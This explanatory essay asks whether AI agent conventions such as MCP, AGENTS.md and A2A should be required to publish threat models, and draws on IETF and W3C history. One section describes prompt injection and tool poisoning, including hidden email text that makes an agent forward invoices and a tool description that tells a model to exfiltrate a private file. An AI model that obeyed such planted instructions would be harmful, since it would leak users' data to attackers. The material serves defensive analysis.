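# Should agent interoperability conventions be required to document threat models?

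## What are agent conventions, and what is a threat model?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads files, searches databases, sends messages and runs commands on behalf of a person or a company, often taking many such steps in a row. To do this, the model needs a way to reach software that its makers did not write. An agent convention provides this through a shared format or protocol, which the agent uses to receive instructions, call tools (programs that do a job for it, such as looking up a customer record) or communicate with other agents.

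A common convention is attractive mostly because it reduces the number of connectors that developers have to build. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security in one such convention, describes the older situation as an "M × N" problem, in which every AI product needs its own connector to every data source. Ten products and a hundred sources would need a thousand connectors. With a common convention, each party implements it once, for a total of 110 implementations.

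A connection shared by several systems can also give an attacker a way into them. In security engineering, a threat model is a written account of what a system protects, from whom, under which trust assumptions, with what defences, and with what remaining risk. Whether agent conventions should have to include a published threat model depends a good deal on how they work.

### One request through MCP

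The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects AI applications to tools and data. It has three participants. The host is the application a person uses, such as the code editor Visual Studio Code. The server is a program that offers tools or data, and it may run on the user's own machine or on a company's remote computers. The client is a component inside the host that handles the connection to one server, so a host connected to four servers runs four clients.

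Suppose a user asks for the weather in San Francisco. Following the example in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the request goes like this:

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` message. The server replies with its tools, and for each one gives a name, a description in ordinary English of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the inputs it accepts. One of the tools is `weather_current`.
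2. The application merges the lists from all its servers into a single registry and makes it available to the model alongside the user's question.
3. The model picks `weather_current` and fills in the inputs. It has no line to the server itself, so its choice goes to the application, which can stop here and ask the user for permission.
4. The client sends a `tools/call` message with the tool's name, the place and the preferred units. The server runs whatever code lies behind that name and returns a line of text: 68°F, partly cloudy, light winds.
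5. The application adds that text to the conversation, and the model writes its answer from it.

The user sees a question and an answer. In between, the model reads the tool's description and the tool's result, which both come from the server rather than the application's makers. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server's set of tools to change over time, so it may differ from the set available when the user first connected. It also says the server should notify clients that have subscribed to such changes.

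MCP also changes quickly. Until July 2026, a client and server opened a connection with a handshake and could then maintain a session. The current version, dated 28 July 2026, removes both, and every request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities. In the release announcement, the maintainers report close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

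### Protocols and plain files

AGENTS.md is a plain-text file that developers put in a code repository (the folder that holds a software project and its history) for coding agents to read. OpenAI released the convention in August 2025. Developers can use the file to explain where the relevant code is, which commands to run, and which files need special handling, according to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation.

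A developer might ask a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent opens the repository, finds AGENTS.md and adds its contents to the model's input, next to the developer's request. If the file names the command that runs the tests and warns against editing a certain folder, the model will usually run that command and leave the folder alone. The model is acting on text that somebody put in the repository, with no server or exchange of messages involved.

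Agent2Agent (A2A), a convention Google launched in April 2025, lets one agent delegate tasks to another. Each agent publishes a "card" that other agents read to learn what it can do and how to reach it. Another convention, Agent Skills, began at Anthropic. It is a format for packaging instructions, scripts and other resources that an agent loads when a task needs them.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a protocol in the strict sense. Its specification uses capitalised key words (MUST, SHOULD, MAY) with fixed meanings taken from internet standards, and applies them to particular messages and parties. For example, a server that offers tools MUST declare that it does, and a tool's name SHOULD be no longer than 128 characters. Developers can test whether a program follows rules like these. Anyone who wants to change the rules writes a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). The project's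 SEP index includes one, now final, that requires conformance tests before a standards-track proposal can reach final status.

AGENTS.md has almost no rules. The convention specifies a file name, leaves the contents to the project's developers, and defines no messages between programs. The product that reads the file determines how much weight the model gives it and whether the agent asks before running a command found there. Many products read it, including Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI.

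So a requirement to document threats would work quite differently across these conventions. With MCP, somebody could hold back a proposal until it included a threat analysis. AGENTS.md has hardly any specification to hold back, and most of the behaviour worth analysing is that of the coding agents. A2A is a protocol, so it resembles MCP here. Agent Skills is closer to AGENTS.md, although a skill can contain scripts as well as prose, which increases the potential harm.

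The divide is not perfectly clean. MCP's rules govern messages, but much of what protects a user happens inside the application, for example when it asks for consent. The specification overview of the Model Context Protocol acknowledges that the protocol cannot itself enforce the overview's security principles. A threat model for MCP would therefore have to cover behaviour that MCP can recommend but cannot enforce.

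### Who runs them

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, now hosts all four conventions. On 9 December 2025 it announced the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). The founding announcement from the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) lists MCP from Anthropic, AGENTS.md from OpenAI, and goose from the payments company Block as the three initial projects. Goose is an agent framework, which is software rather than a convention in the sense used here. By that date, more than 10,000 MCP servers had been published and more than 60,000 open-source projects had adopted AGENTS.md.

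A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) describes this as a move within the Linux Foundation, from its broader portfolio to the body that deals only with agents. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol and that it runs in production in supply chains, financial services and phone operating systems.

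On 22 October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced four more projects, including Agent Skills, bringing its total to ten. The other three new projects are Open Responses (a common format for requests to models from different providers), OpenEnv (training environments) and OpenSandbox (isolated places for agents to run code). The ten also include two pieces of traffic-handling software, agentgateway and Agent Router. The foundation reported 305 member organisations the same day. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were top-tier members when it was founded, so many of the companies that build the agents also pay for the body that hosts the conventions.

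### The parts of a threat model

A front door with a lock has a threat model, even if nobody writes it down. Written out, it would have six parts.

The *assets* are what the owner wants to protect: the people and belongings inside, and the key, because whoever holds it can get to the rest. The *actors* are everyone who could affect whether the lock works, including a passing burglar, the previous tenant who kept a copy of the key, and the neighbour who holds the spare. A *trust boundary* is a point where something passes between parties who should not fully trust each other, such as the doorstep or, less obviously, the moment when the owner hands a key to a cleaner.

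*Attacks* are the things an actor could do: pick the lock, kick the door in, copy the key, or ring the bell and pose as the gas inspector. *Defences* answer particular attacks. A stronger bolt helps against kicking, but the owner needs a new lock cylinder to keep out a previous tenant with a copied key. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the defences are in place. Here it includes a very skilled lockpicker, a dishonest neighbour and the ground-floor window.

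A list of defences is not a threat model, because a reader cannot tell from it which attacks the author considered and which they overlooked. Most people who think about home security, for example, go straight to the bolt. Stating the residual risk also tells later users what the defences were not meant to stop. A new tenant with a valuable violin would learn that the door was never meant to stop a determined professional burglar, and that the violin needs a safe.

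The trust assumptions appear in all six parts. An assumption such as "the neighbour is honest" may be reasonable, but writing it down means people can notice when it no longer holds.

A threat model for software has the same parts. For MCP, Gaire and colleagues name several actors: developers who publish deceptive servers, attackers who tamper with installers or slip changes into updates, and insiders who misuse legitimate servers to reach confidential data. They place the main boundary at the host application, which stands between the model and every server. Their survey also shows how a threat model can become outdated. It describes connections that begin with a handshake and continue as sessions, but the July 2026 version of MCP has neither. Much of the analysis still applies, since a deceptive server is just as dangerous without a session, but readers now have to work out which parts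 do.

### Prompt injection and tool poisoning

Two attacks come up repeatedly in discussions of agent conventions, and both are possible because of how a language model reads text. Most software keeps its instructions separate from the data it processes, but a language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request, tool descriptions and document contents as one stream of text. It has learned to tell these apart to some degree, but its design doesn't guarantee that it will.

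Prompt injection exploits this. An outsider places text in material the model will read, and the text causes the model to follow the outsider's instructions. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the morning's email. One message contains a sentence, perhaps in white letters on a white background, telling the agent to forward the last ten invoices to an unfamiliar address. If the model treats the sentence as an instruction and the agent has a tool for sending mail, the invoices go out. The attacker only had to send an email, without breaking a password or running code on the user's machine. Documents, web pages and the results of tool calls can carry the same kind of text.

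Tool poisoning is prompt injection in the description or other metadata of a tool. A description reaches the model when the application lists the available tools (the second step in the weather example), so a poisoned one can influence the model even if nobody ever calls the tool. A description for a weather tool might add that the model should first read a certain private file and include the contents in its next request. Asking the user for permission does not reliably prevent this, because the user may see a harmless-looking request and never see the sentence that prompted it. Gaire and colleagues describe an attack of this kind that succeeds despite approval checks. A server can also behave well at first and change its descriptions after the user has come to rely on it, which the survey calls a "rugpull".

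An AGENTS.md file exists to give an agent instructions, so a hostile line in it looks like any other line. The risk depends on who can write to the repository, which the file format does not control.

### Four meanings of "required"

People who favour compulsory threat models can mean at least four things. Suppose somebody proposes a new MCP feature that lets a server store a user's answers between requests.

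A **compulsory heading** means that a proposal must include a security considerations section, which discusses the security of the specification. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most internet protocol standards, has asked its authors for this section for decades. The rule takes little effort to apply, and a script could check that the section is there. But an author can satisfy it with one sentence saying that the feature raises no new security issues.

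**Compulsory content** means that the section must cover specified topics. For the storage feature, the author would have to name the stored answers as an asset, list who might want them, mark the boundary between the server and its other users, and state what could still go wrong. The one-sentence version would now fail, but a false or careless answer can still pass if the only check is that every part is filled in.

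Under **compulsory outside review**, someone who did not write the proposal, preferably someone who knows about security, reads the analysis before approval. The effect depends on the reviewer's skill and time, and on whether the reviewer can block the proposal or only comment on it. The analysis does not need to follow a template, since a good reviewer can notice that an attacker has been left out of ordinary prose.

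A **legal duty** means that a legislature or regulator requires the document and can penalise its absence. The other three are rules that a standards body or foundation can adopt for itself and waive just as easily. A legal duty binds people who never agreed to it. It must apply to a person or organisation, most likely a company that maintains a convention or sells products built on it.

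## How did internet standards bodies make security analysis compulsory?

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) made a "Security Considerations" section compulsory in 1993, but did not agree on what authors should write in it until 2003. The IETF publishes its work as RFCs ("Requests for Comments"), a numbered series that includes protocols and guidance on procedure. An author who wants to correct an RFC has to publish another one that updates or replaces it. The old versions stay on the record, so it is fairly easy to trace how the rule developed.

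### An empty section

*Assigned Numbers* (RFC 1060; Reynolds and Postel, 1990) is an 86-page list of the numbers that internet protocols use as identifiers. Its last page has an early example of a "Security Considerations" section, which reads in full, "Security issues are not discussed in this memo." The omission does little harm in a directory, but the sentence became common, and seven years later a group of engineers was looking for a way to get rid of it.

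*Instructions to RFC Authors* (RFC 1543; Postel, 1993) required every RFC to have a section near the end discussing the security considerations of its main topic. The requirement was a single sentence in a document that also set rules for line length, footnotes and authors' contact details. Postel did not explain what the discussion had to cover or who would check it.

His own security section is one line long. It says the memo raises no security issues and refers the reader to Section 6, which is about introductions, although the security rule is in Section 8. The sample memo in his appendix, a specification dated 1 April 1990 for carrying internet traffic by bird, has a slightly better security section, which recommends encryption when the birds fly in a "tactical environment".

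The rule outlived the document. Later guidance credits it first to RFC 2223 and then to RFC 7322.

### The 1997 workshop and Atkinson's draft

In March 1997 the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee concerned with the internet's overall technical design, held a three-day security workshop at Bell Labs in New Jersey. *Report of the IAB Security Architecture Workshop* (Bellovin, 1998) records the twenty-four participants' conclusion that the IETF would have to tell authors what an acceptable security analysis looked like if it wanted them to stop submitting security sections that said only that security was not discussed.

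They were less sure who would do the work. Protocol designers often had neither the time nor the training for security analysis. Security specialists might have no interest in a given protocol, and because the IETF runs on volunteers, nobody could order them to work on it. The participants also wondered whether the IETF's leadership could impose new requirements on working groups that had already started. Some protocols had taken years to agree on, and adding security might mean changing their basic structure. Bellovin's report leaves these questions open.

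It does contain a first attempt at rules for content. Authors were to list the threats to a protocol with "due diligence", a legal phrase that the participants borrowed while disclaiming any legal liability. For each threat, the author would then say which of four things was true:

- The protocol itself reduces the threat.
- Something outside the protocol reduces it, such as encryption at a lower layer.
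- The threat is irrelevant to this protocol.
- Nothing addresses it, in which case the document should warn people not to use the protocol where that attack is likely.

The last option let an author publish a protocol with a known weakness as long as they acknowledged it in the document.

In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, Atkinson (1997) tried to turn the workshop's conclusions into instructions. A reader of the security considerations section should understand the threats, the ways to reduce them, and the risk that remains in using the protocol. The draft required authors to consider, at a minimum, the threats a protocol would face in use across the whole internet, without assuming that a firewall (a filter between a private network and the outside) would protect anyone.

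Atkinson gave examples of what he wanted. A document about TCP, the protocol that sets up most internet connections, should mention SYN flooding, in which an attacker sends a stream of connection requests so that the receiving computer runs short of memory. A document about HTTP, which carries web pages, should mention that eavesdroppers could collect credit card numbers.

The draft was clearly unfinished. It has a bracketed note in place of an outline, another note that a section "seems mis-organised", and a page header left over from another document. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless renewed, and this one expired. Several of its passages reappeared almost word for word six years later.

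### What RFC 3552 asks for

*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) reuses Atkinson's title and some of his text. It was published in July 2003 as RFC 3552, a "Best Current Practice", which is the IETF's label for guidance it endorses. Rescorla and Korver note in the abstract that every RFC must have a security considerations section and that such sections had "been relatively weak". Most of the forty or so pages are a tutorial with examples, and fewer than three give the rules for writing the section.

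RFC 3552 defines a threat model as a description of what an attacker can do. This is narrower than the six-part account of a front door, although the RFC covers some of the other parts elsewhere. Designers use a threat model to identify the threats they are worried about and to explicitly exclude others, since a sufficiently determined attacker can defeat nearly any system.

Rescorla and Korver then describe the threat model that internet protocols normally assume, in which an attacker has almost complete control of the network between two computers. The attacker can read every message, and can remove, alter or forge messages without either computer noticing. A message that appears to come from a bank might therefore have come from anyone.

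By contrast, RFC 3552 assumes that the computers at each end are sound. Once an attacker controls one of them, a protocol can do very little to protect the other, although a good design can limit the damage. The assumption suits an agent much less well than it suits two honest computers on a hostile network, because the agent may receive a poisoned tool description from the very server it meant to contact. As an exception, RFC 3552 says authors should also consider attacks on any single system whose compromise would bring down everything else, such as an authority that issues digital certificates.

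The tutorial also covers weaker attackers, sorting attacks by what they require. A passive attacker only reads traffic, while an active attacker writes to the network and may send forged messages without being able to see the replies. A single theft can involve both kinds of attack, as when someone reads a password off the network (passive) and later logs in with it (active).

The compulsory part is easiest to see in an example. Suppose an engineer specifies a protocol that lets a phone control the heating at home. Under RFC 3552 the engineer MUST consider at least six attacks, and MUST also identify possible denial-of-service attacks:

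- **Eavesdropping:** someone reads the messages and works out when the house is empty.
- **Replay:** someone records an "on" message in January and sends it again in July. This can work even if the message is encrypted and the attacker has no idea what it says.
- **Insertion:** someone forges a new "on" message.
- **Deletion:** someone removes the "on" message during a frost, and the pipes burst.
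- **Modification:** someone changes 18 degrees to 28.
- **Man-in-the-middle:** someone poses as the boiler to the phone and as the phone to the boiler.
- **Denial of service:** someone floods the boiler's controller with messages until it stops answering.

The engineer has to say which attacks are out of scope and why, which ones the protocol protects against, and which ones it is vulnerable to. Rescorla and Korver state that a protocol need not be immune to every attack, so the engineer could satisfy this rule by writing that anybody on the network can freeze the owner's pipes. RFC 3552 mostly requires disclosure, though it mentions one substantive hurdle. The IETF's leadership will not generally approve a standards-track protocol without strong authentication, meaning a reliable way for the parties to check who they are dealing with.

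Some of the other rules seem to address excuses that reviewers had heard before. If an author says the protocol should run over a secure layer such as TLS, which encrypts web traffic, the section must also specify what protection the protocol needs from that layer. Authors also may not discuss only local networks, because protocols designed for closed networks tend to end up on the open internet, networks that look isolated often are not, and a firewall does not protect against insiders.

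Authors must also write down the assumptions behind any authentication method. The model answer, for the old Unix password system, includes its weaknesses: passwords have at most eight characters, attackers can read them off the network or guess them with a cracking program, and the delays between failed logins only work if attackers are impatient.

RFC 3552 uses MUST in its rules on attacks and assumptions, but only a lower-case "should" for a clear description of residual risk. An author who leaves that description out ignores good advice but breaks no explicit requirement. Risk may remain because a related protocol fails, a programmer implements the specification badly, a cipher is too weak, or the danger lies outside the specification. For the heating protocol, an unlocked phone left on a train would be in the last group.

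Rescorla and Korver applied their own guidance to SMTP, the protocol that carries email between servers. The original specification, RFC 821, came before the requirement and had no security section. Its replacement, RFC 2821, had a long and careful one, but it still left out much of what the new guidance called for. They reprinted that section and marked what they thought was missing, including communications security, denial of service and spam.

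### Who can say no

Postel's rule could be enforced at a glance, by checking that a document had a security considerations section. The IETF's *Checklist for Internet-Drafts (IDs) submitted for RFC publication* (2008) lists that section alongside the abstract and the introduction. Judging whether the section is any good takes people, and the IETF has two groups who do this.

The first is the Security Directorate, a pool of volunteers made up of the chairs of security working groups and others chosen for their technical knowledge. The IETF typically assigns each draft to one of them automatically at last call (the final round of public comment) and again before the leadership votes. Working groups can ask for an earlier review while there is still time to change the design. By the IETF's own figures, about fifty reviewers share about twenty documents a month, so each can expect a new one roughly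 every two months. This partly answers the question of labour that the 1997 workshop left open, because draft authors write the analysis and specialists who could not be ordered to write it volunteer to check it.

A reviewer sums up the draft with a label ranging from "Ready" to "Not ready". "Ready with issues" means that the leadership may need to look into a security problem. The reviews do not block a draft by themselves. They are mainly meant to show the area directors, who manage the IETF's technical areas, which documents need their attention. The directorate's instructions describe improving the document as an important but "clearly secondary" aim.

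The area directors, who together form the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), can block a document. A standards-track document needs a "Yes" vote from at least one director, and a "Yes" or "No Objection" from two thirds of those without a conflict of interest (IESG, 2025). It must also have no "Discuss" votes. A director who votes "Discuss" has to explain the problem in writing and may list the changes that would resolve it. The document normally can't proceed until the director withdraws that vote.

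A security director who wants to keep blocking a draft needs at least one colleague's written support. If a document returns to a second meeting with only one "Discuss" objection, and no other director has backed that objection in writing, the document passes provided it has enough other votes. A rarely used procedure for deadlocks requires every director to read the document, and three "No" votes are enough to send it back.

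The IETF keeps a list of problems that often come up in security reviews, last updated in November 2022. According to the list, authors should say what they mean by "secure", assume the attacker described in RFC 3552 unless they explain otherwise, and remember that attackers need not obey a specification's MUSTs. The list also describes the claim to introduce "no new security considerations" as "rarely true". Authors still make that claim, which is the modern version of the sentence in RFC 1060. Lancheng (2026) wrote in April to Tommy Jensen, an area director who had voted "Discuss" on a draft about checking the source addresses of internet traffic. One of Jensen's concerns was a section that the authors now agreed was too general. They replied that the document introduced no new security considerations and offered to delete the section. That may well have been the right answer in this case,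 but it shows that a review can leave a document with less security text than it had before.

### The revision that lapsed

RFC 3552 is still in force. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Nir and Westerlund, 2016) was a draft replacement, published in August 2016. It updated the references but kept the default attacker and the rules on content almost unchanged, including the remark that security considerations sections have been relatively weak. The draft was the personal work of Nir and Westerlund and had no formal standing in the IETF. They never issued a second version, and it expired in February 2017. Because it changed so little, RFC authors probably did not lose much when it expired.

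RFC 3552 did receive one formal update, *Security Considerations for Transient Numeric Identifiers Employed in Network Protocols* (Gont and Arce, 2023), which added requirements for the short-lived numbers that protocols use to label packets and connections. According to Gont and Arce, poorly chosen numbers had led to a series of attacks, from information leaks to denial of service. The update covers only this recurring mistake and does not change the general threat model.

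RFC 3552 has no successor in 2026. In July, the IETF's *BCP 72*, the official home of this guidance, still consisted of the 2003 document and the 2023 update. Threads on the IETF's security mailing list from the end of August to 10 October include a long argument about revising the advice on random numbers, but none about revising RFC 3552. Some of the threads concern drafts for AI agents. If the IETF took up one of those drafts, its authors would have to analyse it under guidance written in 2003. The IETF still seems to favour compulsory sections. In *Early Review of draft-ietf-opsawg-rfc5706bis-03*, McCall (2026) assessed for the Security Directorate a draft that would require a section on operations in all future RFCs.

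### The W3C route

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, borrowed its rules on content from the IETF. People writing a W3C specification work through a security and privacy questionnaire. Onofri (2026), writing from W3C to its security mailing list, explained that a specification needs separate sections on security and privacy considerations, which must contain what section 5 of RFC 3552 calls for. The questionnaire describes a threat model as a convenient way to produce this material but does not require one.

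The specification then goes through horizontal review, in which separate groups each examine it for a single concern, such as security, privacy, accessibility or internationalisation. These reviewers often know little about the technology when they start. If the authors have not explained how it works, they have to work this out from the text, which Onofri says takes more time than any other step.

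W3C's Threat Modeling Guide is meant to help with security analysis. As Onofri summarises it, specification writers first describe the system, preferably with a diagram of where data goes, and list the people it affects. They and the reviewers then look for threats along each flow of data. For security they can use RFC 3552 or STRIDE, a checklist that covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A similar checklist called LINDDUN covers privacy. The reviewers may recommend fixes, but the group writing the specification decides which ones to adopt and which risks to accept. It then publishes the result and revisits it as new threats appear. Onofri illustrates the need for this last step with the Vibration API, which lets a web page make a phone vibrate. People found several ways to abuse it after it was in use, and W3C is now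 reworking it.

The guide's first two steps have no real equivalent in RFC 3552. An IETF author can start from a standard attacker on a standard network. Onofri thinks the web is more complicated, so authors using the guide have to draw the system before anyone can say where the attacker might be.

### The March 2026 debate

On 24 March 2026, Manu Sporny, the chief executive of Digital Bazaar, asked W3C's security and privacy groups whether a group that has written a full threat model still needs to write a security considerations section. He was preparing several specifications for digital credentials and wanted to write one threat model section in place of the separate security and privacy considerations sections. He said the worst outcome would be having to write all three.

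Onofri first answered that a threat model is the full working analysis, and that the security considerations section is the part of it written for outsiders. W3C's Digital Credentials API has both. Sporny wanted a more concrete answer, and Onofri then confirmed that the questionnaire calls for the two sections, while leaving each group to decide whether to put its threat model in them or in a separate document.

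Sporny (2026) replied with a compromise in which his specifications would keep both headings, but the text under them would only point to a threat model containing all of the analysis. He asked whether the security group found this acceptable. Onofri's summary two days later favours separate threat models but neither accepts nor rejects the compromise.

Jones (2026) disliked the whole requirement because it seemed to assume that authors can give a definitive account of threats when they write the specification, which Jones called "demonstrably false". Jones also objected that an analysis inside the standard could not change during the standard's lifetime, and wanted a separate analysis, attached to the standard, that people could update without changing the standard.

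Sporny replied that he did not think the conclusion followed, or that anyone was claiming the analysis was final. W3C had required this kind of analysis for many years, and most of its specifications have a "maintenance mode" in which groups can revise them. A separate document would add procedure, and he thought it would go out of date because it would be such a nuisance to update.

Joe Andrieu, a consultant who also took part, agreed with parts of each position. He described a threat model as a form of self-disclosure because it records what the designers understood when they wrote the specification, and its diagram shows where their analysis stopped. He thought the designers of a style-sheet standard need not consider fraudulent chips in a phone. But he liked the idea of a separate analysis, and suggested a public registry where people could add threats after the working group had finished.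 Jones was not persuaded, and held that a threat model needs to be reviewed every year or so.

Nobody in the exchange disputed Jones's premise that threats change after publication, as the Vibration API shows. But that premise supports a duty to update the analysis, which is a heavier requirement than the one Jones opposed. Sporny's reply also has a weakness, because a maintenance mode only helps if somebody is still doing the maintenance. Onofri was closer to Jones on where to put the analysis. He would keep threat models in Group Notes, which are easier to revise than a finished standard, and use the considerations sections to explain what the standard does about each threat. He conceded that W3C still needs a good way to keep the two consistent with each other.

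### The two bodies compared

| | IETF | W3C |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | One compulsory section on security | Two compulsory sections, on security and on privacy |
| Content | Attacks and assumptions that authors MUST cover under RFC 3552; residual risk only a "should" | The content set out in RFC 3552; a full threat model encouraged but optional |
| Review | A Security Directorate volunteer, usually at last call and before the vote | Horizontal review by the security and privacy groups |
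| Sanction | An area director can block publication, but needs a colleague's support to keep doing so | Reviewers recommend changes, and the group writing the specification decides |

The two bodies ask for more similar content than their procedures suggest, because both rely on the same few pages from 2003. W3C also asks for a separate privacy section and encourages drawing the system and naming the people affected. It has also given more thought to keeping an analysis current.

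The IETF has more power to enforce security review than the W3C. According to Onofri, a W3C group that disagrees with its security reviewers can record the risk as accepted and proceed. An IETF working group that receives a "Discuss" must satisfy the area director who cast it, or wait to see whether any other director supports the objection.

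## Did the requirement change what specifications say?

RFCs discuss security at far greater length than they did before the IETF required a security considerations section in 1993 and issued guidelines on its contents in 2003. It is harder to show that these rules caused the change. *Thou Shalt Discuss Security* (Whitaker, Prasad et al., 2019), the most thorough attempt, measured the security text in 8,437 RFCs spanning 49 years, including every one issued up to August 2018.

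The study compared RFCs from before October 1993 with those from the following decade to estimate the effect of the mandate. It compared RFCs from that decade with those published after July 2003 to estimate the effect of the guidelines.

### Six measures

Suppose the RFC for the home heating protocol has a security considerations section of 300 words, of which 240 are really about security. Another 560 words on security are scattered through the rest of the document. Whitaker and colleagues would score it on six measures:

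- **Presence:** whether the RFC has a section with that heading. This one does.
- **Length:** the number of words in the section, here 300.
- **Topic coverage:** the share of ten security topics, drawn from the headings of the 2003 guidelines, for which the section contains a keyword. Keywords for two topics would give a score of 0.2.
- **Total security text:** the number of words about security anywhere in the RFC, here 800.
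- **Compartmentalization:** the share of that text that is inside the section, here 240 out of 800, or 30%.
- **Density:** the share of the section that is about security, here 240 out of 300, or 80%.

A simple script can find headings and keywords, but the last three measures require deciding which paragraphs are about security. The researchers counted a paragraph if a security expert would recognise it as meant to alert the reader to a possible security problem. Two of them labelled about 1,100 paragraphs by hand and agreed fairly well, scoring 0.74 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A third person settled the disagreements.

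The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to label the rest. They labelled its 127,551 training paragraphs automatically, counting every paragraph inside a security considerations section as security text and every paragraph outside one as something else. They knew many of these labels were wrong and relied on the amount of data to make up for it.

### Before and after

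| Average for each period | Before the mandate | Between mandate and guidelines | After the guidelines | d, mandate | d, guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFCs with the section | 27% | 94% | 99% | 1.89 | 0.31 |
| Length of the section, in words | 39 | 170 | 324 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Share of ten topics covered | 0.009 | 0.068 | 0.130 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Security text in the whole RFC, in words | 319 | 952 | 1,277 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
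| Share of security text inside the section | 24% | 29% | 33% | not significant | 0.15 |
| Share of the section that is about security | 88% | 85% | 83% | not significant | 0.11 |

The *d* columns give the effect size, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual values. If pupils at one school are on average 3 cm taller than pupils at another, and heights within each school typically vary by 6 cm, *d* is 0.5. With bell-shaped data, a random pupil from the taller school would be taller than a random pupil from the other school about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the schools were the same.

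Whitaker and colleagues emphasise that section length rose fourfold and topic coverage nearly eightfold after a mandate that gave almost no guidance. These multiples are large partly because both measures started so low. Sections grew by about 131 words after the mandate and 155 after the guidelines, and topic coverage rose by about 0.6 topics each time.

Even after the guidelines, the average section touched only about 1.3 of the ten topics. This is probably less bad than it sounds, because many protocols have no reason to discuss all ten. Rescorla and Korver reprinted two sections as models for other authors. One, for a protocol that lets a backup router take over from a failed one, scores only two out of ten. The other, their expanded section for the email protocol SMTP, scores six, which is higher than 98% of all sections.

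The average also overstates the length of a typical section. A rise of 155 words with a *d* of 0.37 implies a standard deviation of roughly 420 words, which is more than the average itself, so a few very long sections must be pulling the average up. A 115-word section from an RFC that the researchers examined separately was in the 51st percentile for length, so about half of all sections are no longer than that.

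Some of the sections counted in the 99% contain very little. In the *Writing Security Considerations* discussion on the IETF secdir mailing list, a contributor gave the example of RFC 6520, which adds a "heartbeat" message to TLS. Its section states that the extension introduces no new security considerations and refers the reader to two older RFCs.

### Security text outside the section

After the guidelines, on average, about two thirds of the security text in an RFC was outside the security considerations section. The amounts inside and outside the section both grew over the years, so authors were adding material and not just moving it under the new heading.

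It is unclear whether this is good. Whitaker and colleagues point out that a warning next to the feature it concerns may reach the programmer who is building that feature, while a warning in the designated section is easier for a security reviewer to find. Both readers can also miss a scattered warning. *Our Latest Black Hat Asia Talk*, a post by the security company DREAM, describes such a warning in an early section of the specification for Kerberos, a login protocol. The later section that programmers would follow when building the feature neither repeats the warning nor refers to it. As a remedy, Bellovin's 1998 workshop report had proposed letting authors discuss threats anywhere in an RFC but requiring them to summarise those threats in the security considerations section and say where to find the rest.

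### Drafts that did and did not become RFCs

The researchers also examined 125,946 versions of 33,706 drafts, 6,831 of which had become RFCs. Scores on all six measures tended to rise from the first version to the last. In about half of the drafts, authors wrote the security text at the start and hardly changed it. In the rest, the text grew as the draft neared completion.

At every stage, drafts that became RFCs were more likely to have a security considerations section, and their sections were longer and covered more topics. Whitaker and colleagues think this is because the successful drafts were better developed overall, not because the IETF was weeding out drafts with thin security analysis. That seems right, since an abandoned draft is likely to lack detail throughout.

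The researchers also noticed that the density of the sections became more uniform in the last few versions. Some authors may have added security text late to meet the IETF's expectations, and others may have padded a short section with filler. An analysis added at the end is less likely to change the design. But the researchers do not accuse authors of neglect, because nobody can analyse a feature that does not exist yet.

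### The section came before the mandate

According to the study, the share of RFCs with a security considerations section rose from 0% to over 90% in a single year, before the mandate took effect. This is the largest effect in the table, but its timing makes it the weakest evidence for the mandate.

They place the jump in the year just before the mandate, but their average for the period suggests it came earlier. RFCs are numbered in order of publication, and the mandate is RFC 1543, so about 1,540 RFCs came before it. If 27% of those had the section, that is about 415 RFCs. The first was RFC 1060, in 1990, and only 483 numbers lie between it and the mandate. So roughly 86% of the RFCs issued in that interval must have had the section, which puts the jump in about 1990 or 1991.

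Whitaker and colleagues offer two explanations. The mandate may have formalised what authors already agreed on, or authors may have known it was coming and complied early. A jump two years before the mandate makes the second explanation less likely, since few people prepare for a rule that far in advance.

The Network Working Group had already issued a narrower rule in March 1992. RFC 1311 required the section in every RFC in the "STD" sub-series, which is reserved for standards. *SoK* (2016), a survey of common traps in protocol design, dates the IETF's requirement from that document. If that is right, October 1993 does not cleanly separate documents written under a rule from those written without one.

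The mandate is more likely to have affected the length of the sections than their presence, since most authors were already including one. These early sections averaged 39 words and covered almost none of the ten topics. Length and coverage rose only after the mandate. Postel's rule called for a section that "discusses" security considerations, and the stock sentence saying that a memo does not discuss them plainly falls short of that. He may well have shamed some authors into writing more.

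### No control group

A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. The total amount of security text per RFC rose almost steadily with the year of publication (the rank correlation is 0.93, where 1 would mean the yearly average never fell), so a researcher could pick almost any year as the dividing line and find more security text after it.

Authors had other reasons to write about attackers. The internet opened to the public and to commerce during the 1990s. The 1997 workshop asked authors to list threats six years before the guidelines called for it, and volunteers from the Security Directorate were reading drafts and complaining about what was missing. Whitaker and colleagues describe the mandate as effectively enforced, but they did not measure enforcement, so their results cannot separate the effect of a written rule from that of a reviewer who insists on it. This is a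 serious gap for anyone thinking of copying the rule, because reviewers are much harder to provide than a written rule.

Security text also grew outside the section, where the rule did not require any. Whitaker and colleagues treat this as a welcome side effect of the rule, and it could be, since an author who has to write the section may notice problems elsewhere in the document. But authors may also have become more worried about attacks, in which case the section would have grown even without the rule.

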